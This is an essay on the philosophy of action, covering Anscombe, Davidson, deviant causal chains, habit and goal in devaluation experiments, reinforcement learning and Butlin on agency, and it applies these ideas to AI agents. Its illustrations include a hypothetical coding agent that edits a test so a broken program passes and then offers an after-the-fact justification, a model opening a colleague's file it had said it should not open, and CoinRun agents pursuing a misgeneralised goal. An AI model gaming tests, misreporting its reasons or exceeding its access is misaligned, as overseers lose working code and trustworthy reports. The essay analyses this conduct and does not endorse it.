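Anscombe argues in §47 that a definition based on the question "Why?" does not exclude animals, even though they cannot answer it. If we ask why a cat is crouching and creeping along, someone else can reply that it is stalking a bird. We can say this because there is a wider description of what the cat is doing, it sees the bird, and it acts in a certain way if it catches one. The river in Russell's discussion of desire also has effects that we can describe more widely, such as wearing away a rock, but it perceives neither the rock nor the sea.

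So an onlooker can answer the question instead of the agent, for example by saying that Canela follows someone around the kitchen to get a cookie. This preserves the definition, but the cat still can't refuse the question or express any knowledge of what it is doing. For animals, Anscombe therefore has to rely on perception and on how their movements fit together, which leaves more room for doubt about a dog that only ever sits when told to.

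### What a speaking machine would need

Anscombe's account sets conditions for a machine that talks, although she wrote about people and animals. Suppose a user asks the coding agent why it edited the broken program's test, and it replies, "The expected value was wrong, so I corrected it." This is the kind of answer that gives a reason for acting.

Anscombe also requires the answer to fit what the agent does. If an agent says it edited the test to repair the program, it can't keep treating the edit as a repair once it accepts that the program is unchanged, just as the woman can't look upstairs for a camera she knows is in the basement. The question must also apply under the right description. If the edit hid a fault from another team, but nothing available to the agent indicated this, the agent may have edited the test intentionally, but it did not intentionally hide the fault.

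The agent's words would also have to be related to its action as the shopper's list is to the basket. A language-model agent that explains an edit afterwards has a record of its commands in its input. Another model could read the same record and write the same explanation, just as the detective could guess from his list what the shopper was going to cook. A plan the agent wrote beforehand is better evidence, provided it guides the commands and the agent changes its work when the work doesn't match the plan. An agent that changes the test to suit a broken program is like a shopper who finds margarine in his basket and corrects the mistake by crossing out "butter" on his list.

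On this account an agent can make an edit intentionally without deliberating first and without any inner event accompanying the edit. It doesn't need to speak either, since the cat doesn't. But a model's fluent answer to "Why?" is weak evidence that it acted for the reason it gives, because it was trained on many human answers to that question and can produce a suitable one whether or not the consideration it mentions played any part in the edit. A model can also surround an edit with thoughts and questions, which in a person would incline us to speak of a reason, but the model that opened a colleague's file had just written that it should not open it.

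A user could test the agent's explanation by showing it that the expected value came from the specification and was correct. If the supposed error was its reason for changing the test, we would expect it to restore the value. If it leaves the edit in place and offers a different reason, its first answer was probably an after-the-fact justification.

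## Reasons as causes: Davidson in 1963 and the replies

Anscombe's question "Why?" can show that a man gave money to a hospital intentionally, but not whether kindness or vanity moved him. Donald Davidson answered that the reason a person acts for is the one that causes him to act. He defended this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening paper of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). At the time, many philosophers were sure that reasons could not cause anything. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, does not give Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone else to overturn this consensus, and the causal view has dominated the philosophy of action ever since.

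### Primary reasons

According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair her primary reason. A woman who pulls up weeds, for example, favours actions that will improve her lawn and believes that pulling up weeds is one. People seldom mention both the attitude and the belief, because a listener can usually infer one from the other.

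The attitude may be a desire, a moral view, a sense of duty or a passing urge, and the agent need not think the action is worth doing. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be worth doing, even as he gives in. The paint-drinker has a primary reason, although he is not very different from Quinn's man with the radio, who many philosophers think does not act for a reason.

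When people say that they did something "for no reason", Davidson takes them to mean that they had no reason besides wanting to do it. He can therefore say that every intentional action is done for a reason, including the idle ones that caused trouble for Anscombe's test.

Like Anscombe, Davidson thinks that a reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. A wish to fly to London, England, can explain why a man boarded a plane marked "London", but it does not on its own explain why he boarded a plane to London, Ontario.

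### What "because" means

Davidson's main argument concerns people who have more than one reason to do something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both there. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but Larry goes only because he wants a haircut. Davidson asks what this "because" could mean, if not that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for soda did not.

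Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it and showing how it fits into a wider pattern, rather than by giving its cause. A. I. Melden gave the example of a driver who raises his arm, which we understand once we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson replies that the pattern could be complete and the explanation still false. The driver may be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal, and know that people signal by raising an arm, but raise his arm only to wave to a friend. He has a reason to signal, but that isn't why he raises his arm. Davidson adds that redescribing an event can also give its cause. If we say that an injured woman was burned, we redescribe her injury by mentioning what caused it.

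This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Davidson accepted this and claimed only that the causal view was the best available, "failing a satisfactory alternative".

### Links in meaning and missing laws

Melden argued that no causal view could be right. Following Hume, he thought that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. But we can't say what an intention to signal is without mentioning signalling, so the intention and the action seem too closely linked in meaning to be cause and effect.

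Davidson replies that links in meaning hold between descriptions, while causal relations hold between events, however we describe them. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, but the sunshine and the burn are still two different things. Similarly, if a spark caused a fire, we can call the spark "the cause of the fire". It is then trivially true that the cause of the fire caused the fire, but the spark still caused it.

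Glock (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, finds this reply compelling but thinks that part of Melden's argument survives it. If a woman has every opportunity to do something and doesn't even try, that is evidence that she doesn't want to do it, and this connection is part of what "want" means. Sparks and fires are not connected by meaning in this way. Glock concludes that we talk about reasons differently from other causes, which is compatible with reasons being causes.

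A different objection is that causes fall under general laws, while people with the same reason often act differently. Davidson agrees that no strict law connects reasons with actions. But someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, even if she knows no law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Davidson thinks some law must cover the case, but it need not mention rocks or windows. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. Nobody would look for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events. Similarly, the laws covering Larry's trip to the barber may use only neurological or physical terms.

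Critics also objected that beliefs and desires are states, whereas causes are events. Davidson answered that we often explain events by states, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect. He added that there is usually an event as well, such as a driver noticing that his turn is coming up before he signals.

### The climber who lets go

Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson described a case that his account could not handle. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber had a primary reason for letting go, and it caused his hands to open, but he did not let go intentionally.

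Philosophers call the causal chain in such a case deviant. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action for it to be done for a reason, but he still held that reasons are causes. The climber example shows that having a primary reason that causes a movement is not enough for acting on that reason, though it might still be necessary.

Some deviant chains are easier to rule out. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's reasoning. This excludes the pigs, which were no part of the gunman's plan. It doesn't obviously exclude the climber, since his case goes wrong before his hands open. Adding that his want and belief must first cause him to want to loosen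 his hold doesn't help, because that further want could unnerve him too.

One repair requires the right kind of causation. Many causal theorists now put an intention between the primary reason and the movement. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that a desire for clean teeth will not get anyone to the dentist until she intends to go. Alfred Mele then required the intention to be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. The climber fails this test because he never formed an intention to let go. If he had formed one and it had made him tremble, the trembling would have come between the intention and his letting go. But in ordinary actions too, events in the nerves and muscles come between an intention and the movement of a hand. Mele's condition works only if we can explain why the trembling counts as coming in between and these events do not.

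Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith appeal instead to sensitivity. When someone lets go of a rope on purpose, how he does it depends on the situation. He would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and he would do something else if he noticed that a safety latch fastened it to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would have opened the same way in either case.

Sensitivity distinguishes the climber from someone who lets go on purpose, but it may not be enough either. Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions and stimulates his nerves so that his body carries them out. The patient's movements depend on his intentions in every detail, yet it is doubtful that he is making them. Bishop responded by excluding certain causal chains that run through another agent's actions. His condition implies that the patient is not acting intentionally,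 which is plausible, but a theory that uses the condition to define intentional action must avoid relying on the idea of intentional action in stating it.

Harry Frankfurt thought that causal theorists were wrong to focus on what comes before a movement. He defined the problem of action as explaining the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him" (quoted in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*). In his view, the difference depends on whether the agent guides the movement while it is going on. An agent can guide a movement without doing anything. A driver who lets her car coast downhill may be happy with its speed and direction and never touch the controls, but she is still guiding it because she is ready to step in.

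Frankfurt's account also covers animals. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy has tied strings to them and pulls. Guidance is therefore a good way to separate what creatures do from what happens to them, but guidance alone does not amount to acting for a reason, since it is far from clear that the spider sees anything as a reason to walk. It also matters who or what does the guiding. When the light fades, a mechanism in a person widens her pupils, but she herself does not guide them.

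Causal theorists can also appeal to guidance. Setiya suggests that when someone acts intentionally, her desire causes the movement and keeps guiding it towards what she wants. The climber's desire causes a fit of nerves but does not guide the movement that follows. This may be the most promising repair, but it depends on explaining how a desire guides a movement without assuming that the person is acting intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is no agreed solution, and that some philosophers think rival theories have similar problems.

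### Explaining by context and purpose

Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have to say what else distinguishes Larry's desire for a haircut from his desire for soda. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, separates the question of how we *find out* which reason someone acted on from the question of what *makes it true* that they acted on it.

We find out by looking at the context. In a lecture, Wittgenstein imagined that a student called Taylor, walking with him along a river, suddenly stretched out his arm and pushed him in. Taylor says he was pointing at something, but someone else suggests that he unconsciously hated Wittgenstein. We would believe Taylor if there was a church steeple in view, he had never shown any ill will, and we knew him to be truthful. Queloz argues that such facts can answer the other question too. On this view, the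 reason Taylor acted on is the one that best makes sense of everything he says and does, so we don't have to look for an underlying cause. Julia Tanney also holds that reasons explain actions by placing them in a context, and Severin Schroeder agrees with Queloz that Wittgenstein's followers can answer Davidson.

G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon think that when we give someone's reason, we explain the action by its purpose, and that this is a different kind of explanation from giving a cause. Löhrer and Sehon distinguish one purpose from another by what the person would have done if circumstances had been different. Suppose Mary eats some asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted of nothing, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health.

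William Child objects that how we tell two things apart may not show what the difference between them consists in. A birdwatcher can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and length, without investigating its cause, but the difference between the songs is still that different birds produce them. Queloz replies that this shows only that the difference between two reasons *could* be causal, whereas Davidson needs to show that it *must* be.

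That is a fair reply, but the context view has trouble with cases where the context fits both reasons equally well. The woman who vacuums early, knowing that it will annoy her neighbour, may never mention why she does it, and nothing else in her life may favour one explanation over the other. A defender of the context view can say that there is no fact about which reason she acted on, or that she acted on both, since Wittgenstein allowed that two different explanations of an action might both be correct. This is plausible for some mixed motives. But it seems that she could have acted on only one of her reasons even if nothing in her behaviour showed which one.

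Facts about what would have happened are more discriminating, but they can mislead us when someone has a reserve motive. Suppose Larry would have gone to Gus for the soda if he had not needed a haircut. Then he would have gone even without his desire for a haircut, yet he may still have gone only for the haircut. Sehon can reply that purposes are basic and do not reduce to these facts, but then he has not explained what makes it true that Larry's purpose was a haircut.

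Queloz tries to reconcile the two sides. He agrees with Davidson that giving someone's reason explains why something happened, and that explanations of why things happen are causal. He also agrees with Wittgenstein's followers that reasons are not causes, because a reason is *what* someone believes or wants, not the state of believing or wanting it. For example, Taylor's reason for pointing is that the steeple would please Wittgenstein.

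The two claims are compatible, according to Queloz, because an explanation can be causal without naming the cause. If someone strikes a glass and it breaks, we can say it broke because it was fragile. The cause was the blow, and the glass's fragility explains why the blow had that effect. Similarly, noticing the steeple caused Taylor to stretch out his arm, and his beliefs and desires explain why noticing it had that effect.

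This removes much of the disagreement, but Davidson's question about Larry still arises in a new form. A glass may be both fragile and green, but only its fragility helps explain why it broke. Similarly, Larry has both desires when he notices how long his hair is, and we still need to know what makes only one of them relevant to his setting off.

### Huckleberry Finn's reason

If a reason causes someone to act, he need not be able to put it into words. Davidson agrees with Wittgenstein's followers that people usually know their own reasons without needing evidence. But he thinks they can be wrong, especially when they have two reasons and like one of them better. He gives the example of someone who poisons Charles and believes she is doing it to save him pain, when in fact she is doing it because she wants him out of the way.

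In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who acts *better* than he thinks. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is stealing, and he decides to turn Jim in. But when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds he can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

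Arpaly thinks Huck acted for a good moral reason, though one could say that he was merely too soft-hearted to do what he thought was right. On the raft, Huck has talked with Jim about his hopes and fears and has come to see him as a person much like himself, although he would never put it that way. This is why he can't betray him. If Arpaly is right, someone can act for a reason that he can't state, and even against his own considered judgement.

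The lie alone doesn't show that Arpaly is right. Huck has a primary reason for lying, since he wants to keep Jim safe and believes that lying will do so. He would have the same reason if he were only fond of Jim, or wanted company on the raft. Arpaly's interpretation depends on why he wants to keep Jim safe. If Jim's humanity moved Huck, we would expect him to find it hard to betray other runaways too, once he had got to know them, even if he had no use for their company.

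Christine Korsgaard sets a condition that Huck doesn't seem to meet. According to the abstract of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, she holds that people act for a reason only if they recognise some consideration as a reason and this recognition motivates them. According to the same abstract, this requirement appears to lead to a vicious regress, a worry Korsgaard herself takes seriously. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, also thinks that acting for a reason involves taking something as a reason, but he offers this as an alternative to accounts based on deliberation. Whether his account excludes Huck depends on whether someone can take Jim's fear as a reason to protect Jim while believing that he ought to turn Jim in.

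Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (not the Severin Schroeder mentioned earlier) argued in 2012 that deliberation can't be what makes it possible to act for reasons, because deliberating is itself something we do for reasons. For example, a woman choosing between two jobs deliberates because the choice matters to her. If acting for a reason required deliberating first, she would have had to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to deliberate about *that*, and so on without end.

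Requiring only that she be *able* to deliberate doesn't avoid the regress. If she did deliberate, she would do so for a reason, which would depend on some further possible deliberation, and the regress would start again. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. Deliberation is a tool that sometimes helps these processes work better.

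Anyone who objects that much deliberation isn't voluntary, because thoughts about what to do often just occur to people, has already accepted that some thinking for reasons doesn't need earlier deliberation. The argument removes one objection to saying that the driver at the red light braked for a reason, namely that she didn't think about it first. It doesn't show that she did brake for a reason, which on the causal view depends on what made her foot move.

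### What a causal theorist would look for in a machine

To find out whether the coding agent edited the test in order to make it pass, a causal theorist would look for something in the agent that works like a favourable attitude towards passing. This would lead the agent to try other methods when one fails. She would also look for something that works like the belief that changing the expected value will make the test pass. This should change when the agent learns, for example, that the test file is locked.

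Both states could be present without playing any part in the edit, like Larry's desire for soda, so the theorist would need evidence that they caused it. She could, for example, alter one of the states and see whether the agent still makes the edit. Researchers have looked for such states inside networks since 2022. She need not expect a separate component for each belief, since Davidson, as Queloz notes, denied that beliefs are "little entities lodged in the brain". The agent also would not have to state its reason correctly, or at all.

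Glock reports that Davidson himself denied that animals without language have any thoughts. On this view, Canela could not follow someone around for a reason. A language model does produce sentences, but Davidson also thought that having thoughts requires actual communication with others, and it is debatable whether a model's exchanges with its users qualify. Causal theorists who attribute beliefs and desires to dogs don't have to accept either requirement.

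A causal theorist must still, however, rule out deviant causal chains. The agent's attitude and belief might together disrupt its next command, and the garbled command might happen to delete the test file. The agent would then have no failing test, and the attitude and belief that would give it a reason to delete the file would have caused the deletion, but it would no more have deleted the file on purpose than the climber let go on purpose. The case would be different if the agent checked whether the file was gone and tried another command when it was not.

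## Habit and goal in trained animals and learning machines, from 1981

If a dog sits on command in order to get a biscuit, it should become less willing to sit once it stops liking biscuits. In 1981 two psychologists at Cambridge published experiments on rats that relied on this idea. Their method distinguishes actions that depend on a goal from habits, which a familiar situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the result.

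### The rat that went off its food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then made an experimental group averse to the food it had worked for and a control group averse to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by injecting a rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, after it eats the food. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

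The control group matters because illness might make a rat less willing to do anything, but the rats in both groups had felt ill and lost their taste for one food. It also matters that no food arrived during the test, because otherwise a rat could have pressed out of habit, tasted something disgusting and then pressed less, which would show only that bad results weaken a response. Without food, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced this food and that this food was disgusting.

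Adams and Dickinson ran two versions of the experiment. In one, the rats received the two foods on separate days. In the other, the foods alternated within each session, which makes it harder to argue that the rats had only come to dislike the occasions when they ate the spoiled food. Both versions gave the same result, and later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

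Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson (1990), and later Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, turned the reasoning behind this test into two criteria for goal-directed action. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that it produces a certain outcome (the belief criterion) and on how much the animal now values that outcome (the desire criterion).

An experiment with chicks suggests that behaviour can look purposeful without meeting the belief criterion. Wayne Hershberger (1986) arranged for a food bowl to move away from chicks twice as fast as they ran towards it, and to come to them if they ran away from it. The chicks mostly kept chasing it. Their running seems to have depended on seeing food rather than on knowing what running would achieve.

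Balleine found in 1992 that the desire criterion involves more than hunger. He trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them, then tested them when they were hungry, again without delivering any food. Hunger made them press more only if they had already eaten the food while hungry, and so had learned how good it was in that state.

These criteria closely match the belief and the favourable attitude in Davidson's primary reason. The test also gives evidence of causation, because the experimenter changes the attitude and sees whether the behaviour changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that having beliefs requires the *concept* of belief, so he would not have accepted that the rats acted for a reason. Some philosophers reply that animals can have simpler thoughts, without concepts, and can act for reasons based on those thoughts.

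The rats' behaviour supports this reply. A rat that presses less because pressing brings a food it now dislikes is doing more than responding to a lever. The experiment does not show that the rat could consider whether the food was worth the effort, or criticise itself for pressing. But if acting for a reason requires only that the prospect of an outcome count in favour of the act for the animal, the rat comes close.

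A dog that fails the test is harder to interpret. If it no longer wants biscuits but still sits as promptly as before, it may be sitting out of habit or for praise, which the experimenter has not devalued.

### Practice, in rats and in people

In 1982 Adams reported that the result depends on how much training the rats have had. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after they developed an aversion to it, while rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing despite the aversion. The movement looked the same in both cases, but after long practice it no longer depended on whether the rats wanted the food.

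Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. Rats form habits more readily when a press earns a pellet only after some time has passed, so that pressing faster gains them little, than when pellets depend on the number of presses. Rats that learn to choose between two responses may stay goal-directed even after long training. López, Soto and Bura (2016) also cite contrary evidence on overtraining from Colwill and Triola (2002).

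Producing habits in people through practice has been harder still. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had volunteers press keys for two snacks, then eat one until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while people who had trained for three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce an effect of this kind.

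In one of them, 74 students learned to press one pedal when a signal warned of a shock to one wrist, and another pedal when a different signal warned of a shock to the other. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. On average, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and the extra practice made no reliable difference. A second experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 trials per signal. People who practised most were, if anything, more flexible than those who practised half as much.

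In a third experiment, 43 people earned coins by responding to symbols, some of which they had seen 32 times and others 160 times. After an imaginary stock market crash, they lost points if they responded for certain coins. They had only a second to respond, which should favour habits, but they did equally well with both sets of symbols.

De Wit and colleagues also repeated Tricomi's experiment in New York and Amsterdam. In Amsterdam, the three-day group pressed 11,407 times on average during training and the one-day group 2,105 times. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, and the reduction was similar. However, the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". An action can therefore feel automatic and still depend on whether the person wants the result. So a driver who brakes at a red light without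 thinking is not necessarily braking out of habit in the psychologists' sense.

These failures don't show that people have no habits. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues cite, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. The participants in the five experiments also kept making some responses for things they no longer wanted, though extra practice didn't make them do so more often. Perhaps they had formed habits but could easily override them, or perhaps three days of practice was too short.

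More recent methods have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone game and found that longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after one session of about an hour. However, its first experiment excluded about half the participants, and nobody has yet compared the task with other measures of habit.

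A person who keeps responding for an outcome that has lost its value may have a strong habit, but she may also have weak control over her actions or not know what they lead to. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on devaluation tests, which suggested to researchers that they form habits too easily. But de Wit and colleagues report that in one study these patients' errors were related to how well they knew which response led to which outcome, not to how well they knew which signal called for which response. Passing a devaluation test is therefore good evidence of a goal, but failing is weaker evidence of a habit because it can have these other causes.

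### Stored values and plans

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation of these results based on two methods from reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and chooses by comparing these estimates. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how good those outcomes are, and works out an action's value when it has to choose.

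Suppose that for a model-free learner, pressing a lever has a stored value of 10 and pulling a chain has a value of 6. The food from the lever then becomes worthless. After each press, the learner moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards what the press brought:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

The reward is now 0, so each press removes a tenth of the stored value, which falls from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56. After four presses, pressing still has a higher value than pulling the chain, so the learner presses again. The fifth press lowers the value to 5.90, and the learner switches to the chain.

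A model-based learner switches away from pressing as soon as it learns elsewhere that the food is worthless. It has stored the link between pressing and this food, so it gives pressing a value of 0 before trying it again.

This explains why the rats' aversion was so informative. The rats did not press the lever while they were learning to dislike the food, so a model-free rat's stored value for pressing would not have changed. During the test no food came, so that value would have fallen equally in both groups. The evidence of planning is therefore that one group pressed less than the other, not that pressing declined during the test.

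Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain uses both planning and stored values, and relies on whichever gives the more certain estimate. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact can change the value of many actions. After long training, stored values are accurate too, and they take less work to use. On this theory, overtrained rats keep pressing the lever because they rely on stored values.

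It is less clear that people's habits are model-free. One task that separates the two methods has a first choice that usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other. If an unusual transition is followed by a reward, a model-free learner tends to repeat its first choice, while a planner tends to switch, because the other choice leads more often to the place where the reward was. De Wit and colleagues report that people who planned more in this task also adjusted better to devaluation, as the theory predicts, but that reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In an exploratory analysis, the study that used a phone game even found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour. This may be because a model-free learner still compares the values of its options, whereas in older theories of habit a situation triggers a response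 without any comparison.

### Dretske's red pellets

Whether a creature plans or relies on stored values, we can ask if the meaning of its internal states affects what it does. A soprano may break a glass by singing a word at a high pitch, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Brain states might likewise move the body through their electrical and chemical properties, with their meaning having no effect. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning makes the meaning of internal states affect what a creature does.

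Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Seeing red pellets puts the bird's visual system into a certain state, which at first has no special connection with pecking. The bird pecks at various things, finds the red pellets tasty, and gradually comes to peck whenever it is in that state. This connection forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present, since otherwise pecking would not have brought the bird tasty food. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and that what it represents helps explain why the bird pecks.

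The link between the state and the pellets seems to explain how the bird acquired its wiring last month, but not why it pecks now. Today the wiring and the physical properties of the state are enough to make it peck, and a bird that had the same wiring by accident would peck in the same way.

Dretske's reply depends on his view that behaviour is a process in which an internal state produces a bodily movement, rather than the movement itself. The beak moved just now because the visual state occurred. But this state produces pecking rather than singing because it indicated red pellets while the bird was learning. Similarly, someone who flips a switch makes the bulb light up now, but the electrician's work explains why that switch controls that bulb. Since the bird's behaviour is the process of the state producing the movement, explaining why the state produces *that* movement explains what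 the bird is doing today.

The reply gives meaning a role in explaining behaviour, but it does not separate goals from habits. An overtrained rat may press a lever because a visual state that indicated the lever became connected with pressing when pressing brought food. The rat meets Dretske's conditions even if it would now refuse the food, because its state represents that a lever is there, not that pressing will bring something it wants.

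Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from design or from evolution, which gave Sellars's bees their dance. Butlin mentions the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer and which must have some internal state that correlates with the season. If learning weren't required, this plant and a thermostat would both count as agents. This is a reason to want some further requirement, but as Butlin admits, it doesn't fully justify choosing learning.

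### Reinforcement learners as agents

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it gave every category a probability, and an algorithm then used the correct label to adjust the network. As a result, certain patterns of activity in the network correlate with pictures of pandas, and they cause it to answer "panda" because they correlated with such pictures during training. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it does not seem to pursue any goal.

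Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks sensitivity to how one output affects later inputs. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action changes the situation the system faces next, and the system learns to make use of this. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. A move that earns no points may still be worth making because it leads to a position where the system can earn many.

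DQN learns this by Q-learning, which adds one term to the formula for the lever. The learner moves the stored value of an action towards the immediate reward *plus* the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose opening a door gives no immediate reward and has a stored value of 0, but the best action behind it has a stored value of 8. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, opening the door once raises its value to 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 8), which is 0.72. If the learner keeps opening the door, the value approaches 7.2. Updates like this pass credit for a reward back to the earlier actions that led to it.

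Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to their instrumental value. That means the process must use information about how outputs lead to new inputs and serve to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions. Model-based learners can meet this condition by predicting what their outputs will lead to, and model-free learners by crediting earlier outputs for later feedback.

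Butlin denies agency to several systems that might seem to have it. A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied is not an agent, because it has not learned. A system that only learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices do not change the situation it faces. Language models that have learned only to predict the next fragment of text are not agents, because their outputs did not affect their later inputs during training. He adds that a chatbot built on such a model could take instrumental actions if it predicted how users would respond, evaluated the results and chose its words accordingly.

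Butlin's most debatable case is a network that learns by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. The two systems would behave alike, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because only the original learned from the consequences of its actions. Someone might object that whether a system is acting should depend on what is happening inside it at the time, such as reasoning about what to do. Butlin answers that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before producing an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

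That answer shows that history can distinguish systems that a test for reasoning would group together, but not that history should decide the case of the copy. If a game changed so that a familiar move no longer earned points, and neither system could learn any more, both would keep making the move.

Butlin says that his account of goals does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than habitually. DQN has a goal in Butlin's sense, but because it is model-free, it would respond to devaluation as slowly as the habit learner at the lever. Having a goal in this sense also does not imply that reward feels good, which Butlin treats as a separate question in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*.

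*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, on which the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the results of its possible actions. A learner that only stores values does not seem to have this ability, while a rat that stops pressing for spoiled food probably does. This definition is closer to what acting for a reason requires, because a creature that represents the result of an act can take that result into account when it acts.

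A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning on whole tasks fits Butlin's definition quite well, since each command changes the files and error messages it receives next. But it could meet that definition and still edit test files out of habit, as an overtrained rat presses a lever, even when passing the tests no longer serves any purpose. To find out, researchers have to change the value of passing the tests and see whether the agent still makes the edit.

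## Testing what a trained policy aims at: from Dennett's stance to formal definitions

Before researchers can change the value of passing the tests, they must suspect that passing is the coding agent's goal. Food is an obvious guess for a hungry rat at a lever. A trained network has no known appetites, so we need an account of what would justify attributing one goal to it rather than another, or any goal at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered such an account in his paper "Intentional Systems" (1971) and his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). On his view, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has that goal.

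### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. An engineer could calculate how the currents in its circuits will flow (the physical stance). A programmer could go by what its designers built it to do (the design stance). The computer's opponent doesn't have time to do either, so she assumes that it wants to win and knows the position, and asks which move would then be best (the intentional stance). Dennett thought that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system needs nothing more to have beliefs and desires.

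This avoids the problem that the punch in the stomach raised for Russell. We can predict that a man will look in the kitchen and then in the garden by assuming he wants an apple, but not by assuming he wants a punch, even though a punch would end his search.

The usual objection is that the stance also works on thermostats. If we suppose that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, we correctly predict that it will switch on the heating. We could even predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to.

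Dennett excluded the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the stance. He accepted the thermostat as a minimal case. Its "belief" is hardly about temperature, since the same device, connected to other parts, could control the water level in a tank. If someone gave it eyes that could spot shivering occupants and let it buy its own fuel, each addition would reduce the number of interpretations that fit its behavior and make it more natural to say that it has beliefs about the cold. Dennett thought there was no point at which real belief begins.

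This is a good reply to anyone who expected a sharp boundary. It is less helpful for a system whose behaviour would be the same under either of two goals, and training can easily produce such a system.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a video game called CoinRun to test whether a trained network aims at what its developers chose to reward. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

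The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: in new circumstances, a system still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for in training. The reward was correctly specified, since it went only to agents that got the coin. But during training, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

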